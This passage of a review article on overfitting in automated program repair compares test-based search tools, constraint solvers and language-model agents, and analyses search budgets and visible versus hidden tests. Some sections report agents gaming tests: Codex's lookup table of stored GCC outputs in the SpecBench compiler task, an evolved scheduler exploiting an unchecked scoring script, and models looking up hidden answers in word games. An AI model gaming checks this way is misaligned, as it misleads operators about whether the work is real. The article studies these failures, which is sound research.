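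Smith and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to shorten the patches, which Gao and colleagues also recommend. After GenProg finds a patch, it normally removes the unnecessary edits. Patches did equally well on the hidden tests with or without this step.

The second remedy was voting. When at least three of the 20 runs had produced a patch, Smith and colleagues ran all the patched versions on each input and took the most common answer. This did not significantly improve on GenProg's individual patches. They attribute this to the patches for a given program being too similar for voting to correct their errors.

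### Novice programmers overfit too

Each student had submitted a final version, so Smith and colleagues could evaluate the students the same way as the tools. The students had read the requirements, which the tools could not do, but they never saw the instructor's tests. They saw only an automatic grader's count of how many tests had run and how many had passed.

The students' final versions also often failed hidden tests. The students' results varied more than the tools', but the difference between the students and either tool was not statistically significant. In the earlier technical report, GenProg did slightly but significantly better than the students. The safest reading is that the students and the tools did about equally well, and this can't be extended to experienced programmers.

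The students could not see the tests, so they could not have copied expected answers from them. They could still have stopped working once the grader reported a full score, or misunderstood a requirement that the instructor's tests did not check. A failed hidden test is therefore weak evidence of gaming, and a pass count alone can lead someone to stop too early.

### The same experiment on real Java faults

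Results from 20-line programs may not carry over to real software. Motwani, Soto and colleagues (2022), in *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*, repeated the experiment on 357 faults from five Java projects in Defects4J. They used GenProg, RSRepair and two tools that draw on patterns from developers' past fixes, Par and SimFix. They gave the tools the developers' tests. They built the hidden tests by merging the output of repeated runs of EvoSuite, a test generator, and writing a few tests by hand.

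At least one tool found a plausible patch for 106 of the faults. Motwani and colleagues kept the 71 whose hidden suite ran every statement in the methods the developers had changed and at least 80 per cent of the statements in each changed class. The median hidden suite had 648 tests.

Overall, 74.1 per cent of the patches failed at least one hidden test, ranging from 53.9 per cent for SimFix to 86.2 per cent for Par. The average patched program passed about 96 per cent of its hidden tests, compared with 98.3 per cent for the unrepaired programs.

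Even when Motwani and colleagues took only each tool's best patch for each fault, most patches did not improve on the unrepaired program. Of these 137 patches, 48 raised the hidden pass rate, 50 left it unchanged and 39 lowered it. A real fault usually affects a small part of a large program, so the unrepaired version already passes nearly all the tests, and a high pass rate after the repair is little evidence that the patch helped.

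Motwani and colleagues measured coverage directly this time and did not confirm the earlier finding. Higher coverage was associated with slightly worse patches, though the effect was extremely small.

### Constraint-based repair

Le, Thung and colleagues (2018) found in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair* that constraint-based tools also overfit. These tools don't make random edits as GenProg and RSRepair do, but they depend on the same incomplete tests.

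Le and colleagues studied Angelix, then the leading constraint-based tool for C programs, and its predecessor SemFix. Unlike SemFix, Angelix tries to select the expression that differs least from the original code. They also ran Angelix with two other solvers, CVC4 and Enumerative, which do not use the original expression.

They ran all four on two sets of small programs. The first was IntroClass, the published collection of student programs from Smith and colleagues' experiment. After removing duplicates and programs whose output types Angelix cannot handle, Le and colleagues had 225 programs that failed at least one of the instructor's tests. The second was about 650 faults from Codeflaws, a collection of programming contest entries. They chose types of fault that suit constraint-based repair, such as a wrong comparison in a condition. Codeflaws programs have on average only 3 visible tests,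 which were available to contestants, and about 40 hidden tests, which the organisers used.

| Tool | IntroClass: plausible patches that failed hidden tests | Codeflaws: plausible patches that failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Angelix | 61 of 81 (75%) | 44 of 81 (54%) |
| Angelix with CVC4 | 57 of 71 (80%) | 76 of 91 (84%) |
| Angelix with Enumerative | 48 of 59 (81%) | 80 of 92 (87%) |
| SemFix | 86 of 99 (87%) | 38 of 56 (68%) |

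Angelix has the lowest overfitting rate on both sets, which fits the idea that staying close to the original code helps. More than half of its patches still overfitted.

Another student's median program shows how a solver can produce a wrong patch that passes the visible tests. Angelix treated two of the program's conditions as candidates for repair. From the test with inputs 6, 2 and 8, it inferred that both conditions must be false for that input. Its patch met this constraint and passed all the visible tests, a quarter of the instructor's suite, but gave the wrong answer for 8, 2 and 6. When Le and colleagues gave Angelix half of the suite, this second input added the constraint that the second condition must be true for 8, 2 and 6. Angelix then found a patch that passed every hidden test.

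These tools return the first expression they find that passes the visible tests. Le and colleagues suggest generating several candidates and ranking them instead.

One extra test changed the outcome in that example, but Le and colleagues found that the size of the visible suite had little overall effect. Their counts are less clear-cut than that finding. IntroClass showed no consistent pattern. On Codeflaws, all four tools had their lowest overfitting rate with the full visible suite, and Angelix's rate fell from 88 per cent with a quarter of the tests to 54 per cent with all of them. The comparison is rough because they pooled five random samples for each of the smaller suites.

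Who wrote the visible tests mattered only for some solvers. When Le and colleagues made the generated IntroClass tests visible and hid the instructor's, the rates for CVC4 and Enumerative rose to about 95 per cent, while those for Angelix and SemFix barely changed.

Results on larger programs are similar. In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018), three tools, including the constraint-based Nopol, produced patches for 47 of 224 faults in Defects4J, but manual analysis showed that most of the patches were incorrect. *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (2026) cites a study of ten tools in which most patches overfitted, whether the tools used search, constraint solving or learning from past fixes.

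### Language models and tests written from the issue

Because SWE-bench tasks come without a failing test, many repair systems ask a language model to write one from the issue, then use that test to choose or improve a patch. This visible test can itself be wrong, since a model that misreads the issue may write both a wrong patch and a test that the patch passes.

Ahmed and colleagues used this arrangement to measure overfitting rates on 449 tasks. They took the patches from one existing system, Agentless, and the tests from another, e-Otter++.

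They then tried to rescue the patches that had failed their generated tests. In each round, the model received the code, the test and the logs from running it, and decided whether to change the code or the test. The loop scored each pair of patch and test as

score = ⅓ (test fails on the old code) + ⅓ (test passes on the new code) + ⅓ (coverage)

The first two terms are 1 if true and 0 if false. Coverage is the share of changed lines that the test runs. The loop kept a new pair if it scored higher than the previous one. The loop ended when the test failed on the old code and passed on the new code, or after 15 rounds.

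| Model | Failed hidden tests before refinement | Failed among patches that refinement added | Failed after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 of 229 (21.8%) | 14 of 22 (63.6%) | 64 of 251 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 58 of 176 (33.0%) | 13 of 22 (59.1%) | 71 of 198 (35.9%) |

Most of the patches that refinement added were false fixes by this measure. But the added patches come from tasks where the first attempt had already failed its test, and these tasks are probably harder, so the result does not prove that refinement made good patches bad. Wu and colleagues also caution against extending the result to every kind of test-guided refinement.

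Claude's loop produced a small net gain of five resolved tasks out of 449. Its patches passed the hidden tests on eight tasks, but one of these had been resolved before refinement, and two other tasks went from resolved to unresolved.

The loop also relied heavily on its tests. In 18 of its 22 successes, Claude changed only the code, and in three it changed only the test. If the generated test is wrong, changing the code to pass it moves the patch further from the fix requested in the issue.

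### Hiding the content of the tests

One remedy is to hide the test from the model but tell it whether its patch passed. Ahmed and colleagues first hid the test but kept other hints, such as the line the model had flagged as suspect and the relevant line of the issue. Then they removed those hints too and told the model only that the test had not yet gone from failing to passing.

| What the model received during refinement | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: added patches that failed hidden tests | GPT-4o: added patches that failed hidden tests |
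|---|---|---|
| The test and the hints | 14 of 22 (63.6%) | 13 of 22 (59.1%) |
| The hints only | 13 of 18 (72.2%) | 12 of 17 (70.6%) |
| Neither | 8 of 14 (57.1%) | 11 of 16 (68.8%) |

Hiding the information reduced the number of false fixes, mainly because fewer patches passed the generated test. It also reduced the number of correct patches. The share of passing patches that were false fixes did not fall consistently, and with so few patches, the differences between rows could easily be due to chance.

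The effect almost disappears when the patches from before refinement are included. With neither the test nor the hints, Claude's overall rate would be 58 of 243 (23.9 per cent) instead of 25.5 per cent. GPT-4o's would be 69 of 192 (35.9 per cent), the same as with everything visible.

This makes sense because the loop still used the test result to decide when to stop, so hiding the test's content did not remove the test from the search. The students were in a similar position with their grader.

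Asking a model to ignore visible tests is not a substitute for hiding them. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) studied models writing new code and found that putting tests in the prompt raised pass rates, although it made some previously passing tests fail, fewer than it fixed. Explicitly telling the models not to use the tests did not significantly reduce the gain.

### Revealing the real tests

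Ahmed and colleagues also simulated perfect test generation by giving the refinement loop the developers' own tests for the issue. They kept only the tests of existing behaviour for the final judgement. Among the patches that passed the revealed tests, 13 of Claude's 223 (5.8 per cent) and 22 of GPT-4o's 194 (11.3 per cent) broke existing behaviour.

These rates are much lower than 25.5 and 35.9 per cent, but the final judgement was also easier because the models could now see the tests most likely to catch a false fix. A patch that special-cased those tests would have counted as a success. The experiment still shows that even the developers' own tests for an issue do not protect the rest of the program. It also suggests that bad tests were not the main obstacle for these models, since Ahmed and colleagues report that Claude gained only 14 tasks out of 449 from having the real tests.

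Both models are old, and current agents resolve far more tasks, so these percentages should not be used as estimates for systems in use today. However, *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek models and found that overfitting patches were frequent and could pass the developers' tests.

### Why the rates cannot be averaged

Smith, Le and Ahmed each used one set of tests to select a patch and a separate set to judge it. Their designs differ in almost every other respect.

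| | Smith and colleagues | Le and colleagues | Ahmed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Student homework in C | Student homework and contest entries in C | Real Python projects |
| Repair method | Mainly random and genetic search | Constraint solving | Language models |
| Visible tests | The instructor's | The instructor's, or those available to contestants | Written by a model from the issue |
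| Hidden tests | Generated from the instructor's solution | Generated, or the contest organisers' | The developers' |
| Main measure | Share of hidden tests that a patch passes | Share of plausible patches that fail any hidden test | Share of plausible patches that fail any hidden test |

The main measures are the mean pass rate, which is the average share of hidden tests that a patch passes, and the overfitting rate, which is the share of patches that fail at least one hidden test. If ten patches each fail one of eight hidden tests, the mean pass rate is 87.5 per cent and the overfitting rate is 100 per cent. Motwani and colleagues' patches had a mean pass rate of about 96 per cent and an overfitting rate of 74 per cent.

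Overfitting rates are hard to compare across studies because a larger hidden suite has more chances to catch a false fix. If each hidden test independently has a 2 per cent chance of exposing a particular false fix, a suite of 8 tests would catch it 15 per cent of the time and a suite of 40 would catch it 55 per cent of the time. Hidden tests can also raise the rate by wrongly rejecting correct patches.

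Overfitting rates also have different denominators, because each rate leaves out the tasks for which the system found no plausible patch. A tool that attempts only easy faults can have a low rate and repair very little. A change to the search can change both the numerator and the denominator, as refinement did in Ahmed and colleagues' study. Wu and colleagues examined 33 studies of patch correctness and declined to combine their rates for this reason.

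Comparisons within one experiment are safer, provided the programs and hidden tests stay the same and only one thing changes. Someone choosing between two repair systems will therefore learn more by running both on faults in their own programs, with the same visible and hidden suites, than by comparing published rates.

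## Setting the search method and the time budget

The operator of a repair system chooses its search method, its time limit and which passing patch it returns. These choices affect the number of false fixes even if the tests stay the same. A longer search usually repairs more faults, but it can lower the share of returned patches that are correct.

### Why more search can yield more false fixes

Suppose a system generates candidates independently and returns the first one that passes the visible tests. Each candidate is a correct patch with probability *c* and a false fix with probability *w*. All other candidates fail a visible test, and the system discards them. The search ends at candidate *k* with a correct patch if *k* − 1 candidates fail and the next one is correct, which has probability

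(1 − *c* − *w*)<sup>*k*−1</sup> × *c*

Adding this up for every *k* from 1 to a budget of *N* candidates gives

P(the system returns a correct patch) = *c*/(*c* + *w*) × (1 − (1 − *c* − *w*)<sup>*N*</sup>)

The factor after the multiplication sign is the probability that the search finds any plausible patch, and only this factor depends on the budget. Once the system has a plausible patch, that patch is correct with probability *c*/(*c* + *w*), whether the limit was ten candidates or ten thousand. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the same formula for a system that generates all *N* candidates and picks one at random from those that pass.

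So for a single fault, a larger budget does not make the returned patch any less trustworthy. Across many faults it does, because faults differ in difficulty. Take 50 easy faults with *c* = *w* = 0.02, and 50 hard faults that the system cannot repair (*c* = 0) but can occasionally make pass (*w* = 0.002). The expected results are:

| Candidates allowed per fault | Correct patches | False fixes | Share of returned patches that are correct |
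|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.4 | 9.4 | 47% |
| 100 | 24.6 | 33.6 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 25.0 | 68.2 | 27% |

Raising the limit from 10 to 100 adds about 16 correct patches but also 24 false fixes. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds less than one correct patch and 35 more false fixes. At 100, the system has already found a patch for nearly every easy fault, and almost all the additional patches are for faults it cannot repair.

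So a patch found late deserves less trust. In this example, a plausible patch is correct 47 per cent of the time if it is the 10th candidate, 15 per cent if it is the 100th, and less than 1 per cent if it is the 200th.

The example assumes that every candidate patch for a fault has the same chance of success. For an agent that reads test output, that chance changes between attempts. The agent may use the output to find the cause of the fault, or to find which value to special-case.

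### The limits of resampling

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) observed the same pattern in language models that write short functions. They drew 200 programs per task from each model, accepted the first to pass the tests in the HumanEval benchmark, and checked it against the much larger test suite of HumanEval+. The share of accepted programs that failed the larger suite rose with the number of attempts. Most tasks were either very easy or very hard for a given model, so after a few attempts mostly hard ones were left.

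They then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false fix a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they tested, even though they assigned no penalty to computing time. If the penalty was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero. In the example above, if the penalty for a false fix is half the value of a correct patch, the same calculation gives a net value of 3.7 with 10 candidates, 7.8 with 100 and −9.1 with 1,000.

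No number of attempts can raise accuracy above *c*/(*c* + *w*), and Stroebl and colleagues found that this limit is lower for weaker models. Even with unlimited attempts, some weaker models could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

Iyengar reports a result that seems to contradict this. On HumanEval, 1.5 per cent of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests, compared with 31 per cent of GPT-4o's. The two findings are compatible because Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, while the earlier finding measures the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose a strong model gets 90 of 100 programs right. About 3 of its 10 wrong programs pass, so about 3 per cent of its passing programs are wrong. If a weak model gets 20 right, about 1.2 of its 80 wrong programs pass on average, which is nearly 6 per cent of its passing programs.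 A better model can therefore have a lower false-fix rate even though the same tests miss a larger share of its wrong programs. An operator who changes the model should measure the false-fix rate again.

These models are obsolete and the tasks are single functions, so the best limits from 2024 are only of historical interest. Even then, they varied between models. The share of false fixes rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. Some tasks were also ambiguous about unusual inputs such as an empty list, so the larger test suite probably rejected some acceptable programs. The ceiling applies to any model, as long as the tests sometimes pass a wrong program.

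### Larger search spaces

Long and Rinard, whose counts showed how rare correct patches were, also measured what happens when a search has more edits to choose from. They gave SPR and Prophet 12 hours per defect and varied the search space in 16 ways. The tools considered the 100, 200, 300 or 2,000 most suspicious statements, with or without two more elaborate kinds of edit. For 24 of the 69 defects, at least one of these spaces contained a correct patch. The results for Prophet on those 24 were:

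| | Standard space (200 statements) | Largest space (2,000 statements and both extra kinds of edit) |
|---|---|---|
| Defects with a correct patch somewhere in the space | 19 | 24 |
| First plausible patch was correct | 15 | 6 |
| First plausible patch was a false fix | 7 | 11 |
| No plausible patch within 12 hours | 2 | 7 |

The largest space contained a correct patch for every defect, but Prophet returned fewer than half as many correct patches from it. SPR's total fell from 11 to 7. In the formula, the extra edits added more to *w* than to *c*.

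A longer time limit might have produced patches for the seven defects where Prophet ran out of time. It would not have changed the other 11 failures, because Prophet had already stopped at a false fix. Counting timeouts and false fixes separately would therefore help an operator decide whether to extend a search.

Changing the order in which a tool tries its candidates can help more than a larger budget. Prophet starts with the candidates that most resemble past human fixes. Long and Rinard considered a developer who reads up to ten plausible patches per defect and stops at a correct one. They calculated that the developer would find correct patches for 16 defects after reading 84 patches in Prophet's order, but would expect to find only 12 or 13 after reading about 125 in random order.

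Prophet could also run for the full 12 hours instead of stopping at its first plausible patch. In the standard search space, this produced a correct patch for 18 defects instead of 15. But the output contained 2,849 plausible patches, of which 25 were correct, so the extra search is useful only to someone with a good way to pick out the correct ones.

### Returning the highest scorer

Many newer systems generate a pool of candidates and return the one with the highest score, which may be the share of visible tests passed or a rating from another language model. Iyengar shows that as the pool grows, the probability of a correct result approaches the share of correct candidates among those with the very highest scores. A larger pool therefore helps if that share is high, but does harm if wrong candidates can outscore correct ones.

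Suppose one candidate in a thousand exploits a flaw in the tests and outscores every solution that doesn't. A pool of 10 has a 1 per cent chance of containing such a candidate, and a pool of 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance. Whenever the pool contains one, the system returns it. An operator who tries the system a few times with a small pool will probably not see the problem.

A good scorer can greatly improve results when an agent makes several attempts at each task. In *SWE-World* (2026), an agent resolved 55.0 per cent of SWE-bench Verified tasks with one attempt each. It resolved 68.2 per cent when a model trained to predict test results chose among eight attempts. Two other rating models, choosing among attempts by the same agent, reached only 59.4 and 59.6 per cent. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) gave its raters 32 attempts per task and still found a significant gap between the patch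 they chose and the best one available.

Scorers do not transfer reliably from one kind of task to another. Iyengar examined a rating that combined many judges and reward models. On a set of mathematics problems, it selected correct answers to 86 to 93 per cent, compared with about 81 per cent for individual judges. On a set of science questions, it selected correct answers to only 43 per cent, compared with 46 to 49 per cent for a single judge.

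Adding more tests from the same source may not help either. *Verification Trap* (2026) used model-written tests to choose among 64 candidates on tasks whose descriptions contain a false premise. Raising the number of tests from 5 to 30 hardly changed how often the system chose wrongly on one benchmark, and helped modestly on another. The added tests still tended to miss the cases that would expose the false premise.

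A system can also refuse to return any patch that scores below a threshold. Iyengar tried this on SWE-bench Verified with a model that rated patches from 0 to 1. When the agent had only one attempt, rejecting patches rated below 0.5 lowered the share of resolved tasks from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent, because the filter rejected some correct patches. With four or more attempts, a strict threshold worked better. But returning nothing and returning a false fix count the same in the share of resolved tasks, so an operator for whom false fixes are more harmful may want the filter even for a single attempt.

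### SpecBench: longer searches on larger programs

Zhao and colleagues built SpecBench to measure the visible-hidden gap on large programs. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, about 1,500 lines long in the reference version, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent receives a specification, starter code and visible tests that each check a single feature. The hidden tests combine features. For a database, visible tests might cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time, while a hidden test requires all three in one query. There are 1,779 visible and 2,783 hidden tests, and the reference programs pass them all.

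They ran three coding agents. Codex used GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code used Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode used several other models. An outer program called each agent repeatedly, following one of three search strategies:

- AIDE keeps a tree of program versions and usually builds on the one with the highest visible score. It can also start a new draft.
- Linear refines one version again and again, and returns the last.
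- Autoresearch also refines a single line of versions, but returns the one with the highest visible score.

Each step had a limit of 10 minutes, or 20 for compilers, and a full tree search typically took two to four hours.

The final programs passed nearly all the visible tests under most combinations of agent and strategy, but their hidden scores varied widely. The gap between visible and hidden scores was about 43 to 48 points for Claude Code under all three strategies. Codex had its best hidden scores with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode did worst with AIDE. No strategy was best for every agent, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the strategy matters less than the model. Models that did better on MMLU, a general knowledge test, tended to have smaller gaps.

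#### The gap by search step

More search did not reliably close the gap. For Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap started fairly small and grew in the later steps. OpenCode had the largest typical gap for most of the run. The typical gap rose late in the search with AIDE and Linear and stayed flatter with Autoresearch. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap was large throughout and often widened.

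An earlier study by the same team, printed as an appendix, found a steeper rise. Agents spent 100 steps speeding up small programs for graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of the program, and the hidden score was the training speed of a whole AI model that used it. The share of tasks that improved on the visible score exceeded the share that improved on the hidden score by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 at step 100. Not all of this gap is gaming, since a real improvement to one component may not measurably speed up the whole model's training.

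The late growth may be partly due to the time agents need to find an exploit. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), three models played series of ten word-guessing games in which they could look up the hidden answer, and they kept their memory of earlier games in the series. The models often played several games before discovering the exploit, but once a model had used it, it nearly always used it again in the remaining games.

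#### The gap by program size

In SpecBench, larger programs had larger gaps. The abstract gives the increase as 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, and the main text gives 27. The 27-point figure is for the 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, so it doesn't measure how much a typical gap grows. Program size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000.

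Size is also tied up with test coverage, because the larger programs did not come with more visible tests:

| Size of reference program | Tasks | Average lines | Average visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 4.8 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 1.2 |

The largest programs had about a ninth as many visible tests per line as the smallest, so some of the growth in the gap could come from sparser testing rather than program size.

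#### The gap by visible coverage

Zhao and colleagues also added visible tests that combine features, while keeping the hidden tests the same. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler task, and barely changed on several others. They suggest that such tests help when an agent can build the combined feature but had no incentive to, and do little when the combination is too hard for it.

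The database result is less precise than it looks, because that task has only 11 hidden tests and each one is worth 9 points. A gap can also shrink simply because the new visible tests are harder and lower the visible score. (Larger visible suites also take longer to run, which matters under a fixed time limit.)

#### The compiler that search rejected

The C compiler task shows how choosing the highest scorer can discard the better program. In one AIDE run, Codex wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. Later in the run, Codex compiled the visible test programs with GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. The resulting program recognised each visible test program and printed the stored output, so it passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE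 selected the lookup table because its rule was to choose the program with the highest visible score.

If the run had ended before Codex wrote the table, AIDE would have returned a real, if incomplete, compiler.

### Does the gap measure hacking or inability?

Zhao and colleagues treat every positive gap as reward hacking, but several of their findings suggest inability instead. They found few deliberate exploits when they inspected the generated programs. Most failures came from features that did not share information, or from unusual inputs the agent had overlooked. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits a lack of ability at least as well as a greater tendency to cheat.

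The clearest evidence comes from Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, using a well-known test suite other than SpecBench. It passed 97.8 per cent of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap came from hidden tests that feed the compiler invalid programs, which it accepted instead of reporting an error. Gaming the visible tests cannot explain the gap, because the compiler was not built against them.

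*Countdown-Code* (2026) identifies reward hacking more carefully. A program must pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones, and a separate model that examines the code and both sets of tests must also judge that the program exploits the visible tests.

Inability does not fully explain these results, though. Codex had written a partly working compiler before it wrote the lookup table. The large improvement on the database task also suggests that the agents could combine more features than they had, but that the visible tests gave them no reason to.

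For setting a budget, the cause matters less than whether more search still improves the hidden score, which the gap alone does not show. A program that goes from passing 50 per cent of visible tests and 40 per cent of hidden ones to passing 95 and 60 per cent has become much better, even though its gap has grown from 10 to 35 points. The late growth in SpecBench's gaps therefore does not prove that the later steps made the programs worse. An operator should plot both scores against the budget and consider stopping where the hidden score levels off or falls.

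### Free-running agents and fixed workflows

Some systems let the language model decide at each step whether to read code, edit it or run a test. Others take it through a fixed sequence, such as finding the fault, writing several patches and choosing one. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) compared both designs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

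A patch counted as overfitting if it passed the test that the system had written to reproduce the fault but failed the benchmark's tests. SWE-agent, which chooses its own steps, had an overfitting rate of 17 to 26 per cent, depending on the difficulty of the tasks and the model. Agentless, which follows a fixed workflow, had a rate of 4 to 5 per cent. Both systems were tested with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

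A plausible explanation is that SWE-agent keeps revising one patch until its own test passes, while Agentless uses tests to choose among patches it has already written. This would fit Ahmed and colleagues' finding that most of the patches added by refinement were false fixes.

The size of the difference is uncertain because each system wrote its own tests, so the two had to pass different ones. Ceka and colleagues also describe the rate as a share of all tasks with a patch, not only of those whose patch passed the system's test, so a system whose patches rarely pass its own test would automatically have a low rate. Ahmed and colleagues' much higher rates of 21.8 and 33 per cent also came from Agentless patches, so a fixed workflow does not guarantee a rate of 5 per cent.

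The designs also produce patches of different lengths. Agentless changed about 22 lines on average, in one file, compared with about 38 lines in the developers' own fixes. SWE-agent's patches averaged 102 lines with Claude and 246 with GPT-4o. Those of OpenHands, another free-running agent, averaged 474 with Claude and 331 with GPT-4o. Long patches are harder to review, but Agentless sometimes corrected a fault in one place and missed it in others, while SWE-agent handled repairs that needed extensive changes.

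Different systems often succeed on different faults. Of 261 tasks of moderate difficulty, at least one of five systems resolved 168, but all five resolved only 27. Running several systems and accepting a patch from any of them can therefore fix more faults, but it also increases the search budget, so the operator collects every system's false fixes along with its correct patches.

### Rankings that change with the budget

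A comparison at one budget can name the wrong winner for another. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, compared three search methods, EvoX, OpenEvolve and AdaEvolve, which repeatedly ask a language model to improve existing programs. They ran each method 40 times on each of five optimisation tasks, with 200 steps per run. One task was to plan the cheapest way of broadcasting data between cloud computing sites:

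| Method | Average score of one run (rank) | Best score of 40 runs (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 (1) | 1.59 (2) |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 (2) | 1.52 (3) |
| EvoX | 1.19 (3) | 1.82 (1) |

*Scores in thousandths; higher is better.*

EvoX is the worst choice for a single run and the best for 40 runs. The best way to divide a budget between more runs and longer runs also varied between methods. On a task about scheduling work for language models, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 steps, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 steps.

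On another task, AdaEvolve ranked first at 40 runs because of an exploit. Programs had to schedule 300 database transactions as efficiently as possible, but the scoring script did not check that every transaction was scheduled. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled 3 of the 300 and scored more than four times as high as the best program of either other method. Only 2 of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found this exploit, so a random sample of three of those runs would have had about a 15 per cent chance of including at least one that did.

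The unit of the budget also matters. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) used the logs to count tokens, the pieces of text a language model reads and writes. A single candidate required between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the method and task. On one task, one method used 1.9 times as much computation as another for the same number of candidates.

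Independent sampling, which asks for a new program from the task description each time, cost only about a sixth as much per candidate. At equal token cost, and once exploits were removed, the three methods beat independent sampling by 5 per cent or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. In the other three, all on one geometry problem, they beat it by 23 to 28 per cent. The evolutionary methods were still improving at the largest budget tested, so longer runs might help them more.

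These tasks involve optimising a numerical score, not repairing programs, so the exact rankings don't apply to repair tools. But repair tools also differ in how much they gain from extra runs and in the resources each candidate requires.

### Repair studies that vary the budget

Few repair studies vary the time limit directly. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) tested three limits, in the ratio 10:20:50, on faulty deep-learning programs. Larger limits gave more improvements and more consistent results. Even random search found statistically significant improvements in 14 cases at the shortest limit, 17 at the middle one and 23 at the longest. This counts against a general rule that short searches are better. But an improvement in a measured score is a weaker standard than a correct patch, and the counts exclude false fixes, which an operator would have to weigh against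 the gains.

*Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025) varied the number of candidate patches. Each model wrote 200 patches per bug, and people checked the plausible ones. For the best model, DeepSeek-Coder, about 77 per cent of the correct patches were among the first 30. The study then adopted 30 as its limit to save resources. This limit cuts the number of candidates by 85 per cent but misses almost a quarter of DeepSeek-Coder's correct patches.

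Neither study reports how the share of false fixes changes with the limit. This is what an operator most needs to know, so it is worth measuring.

### Choosing and reporting a budget

An operator can choose a budget from one set of long trial runs:

1. Collect past faults that have reference fixes and hidden tests. Keep them separate from the faults in the final evaluation, because repeated use of a hidden set makes its results less reliable.
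2. Run the system on them with the largest budget that is affordable. Record every plausible patch, with its position in the search, the tokens used and the time taken.
3. After the search, judge the patches with the hidden tests, and read a sample of them.
4. Use the records to work out which patch the system would have returned at each smaller budget.
5. Decide how many correct patches would make up for one false fix, and choose the budget with the highest net value.

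Trials like this seem to work better than fixed rules. Iyengar used a small labelled sample to decide how many candidates to generate and how strictly to check them. On new tasks, these choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible ones, while every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

It may help to set different budgets for different kinds of fault. *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (2025) ran an agent 20 times on each bug. The agent found a plausible patch for 68 per cent of the bugs where a test's result depended on the order of the tests, but many of these patches were wrong because the evaluator checked only one order. It found a plausible patch for only 25.6 per cent of the bugs reported by people, but those patches were mostly correct. More attempts are therefore safer on bugs reported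 by people, while order-dependent bugs need a better evaluator before a larger budget.

A system that returns the first plausible patch should stop searching once it finds one, since further candidates for that fault cannot improve the result. In Iyengar's experiments, this saved 5 to 25 per cent of the budget, with the greatest savings at the largest budgets. Using the saved time on unsolved tasks raised the success rate by about half a point. That rate includes no penalty for false fixes, which are most likely on unsolved tasks.

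Clock time alone is a poor way to state a budget. *On the Efficiency of Test Suite based Program Repair* (2020) notes that the developers of one tool, ACS, allowed it 30 minutes per bug, while SimFix's developers allowed 5 hours. Even for one tool, running time may not be proportional to the number of patches tested. PraPR tested about ten times as many patches per bug on one Java project as on another, but took 20 times as long. Clock time also depends on the machine, so every system in a comparison has to run on the same one.

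A limit on the number of candidate patches is easier to reproduce than a time limit. *Enhancing Automated Program Repair via Faulty Token Localization and Quality-Aware Patch Refinement* (2025), for example, states that its search ends after 50 patches or at the first plausible one. For language models, researchers should add the number of tokens, since candidates vary so much in the resources they use. Wu and colleagues also ask researchers to report the resources used to generate patches together with those used to test them. They point out that results based on the best patch from a large pool measure something different from results based on the first plausible patch under a fixed limit, so researchers should report the selection rule.

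Results at several budgets are more useful than results at one, and the records from a single long search can supply them all. A table of these results should have one row per budget, giving the number of correct patches, false fixes and faults without a patch. For the 100 faults in the example above, the row for 1,000 candidates would contain 25, 68 and 7. If the system also reports each patch's position in the search, reviewers can check the patches found last most closely.

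## Choosing the tests the system may see

The operator can change the visible tests, just as they can change the time budget, but adding more does not always help. Smith and colleagues found that repair tools produced better patches when given more of the instructor's tests, while Zhao and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding visible tests in SpecBench. This is partly because an extra test has different effects during a search and after it.

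### Filtering finished patches or guiding the search

Suppose an operator has some extra tests with correct expected outputs and runs them only on finished patches. This removes some false fixes and keeps every correct patch, but it can't produce new correct patches.

If the operator adds the same tests to the visible suite, the search no longer stops at a false fix that fails them. It continues and may reach a correct patch, or a different false fix that the extra tests miss. Each candidate also takes longer to test.

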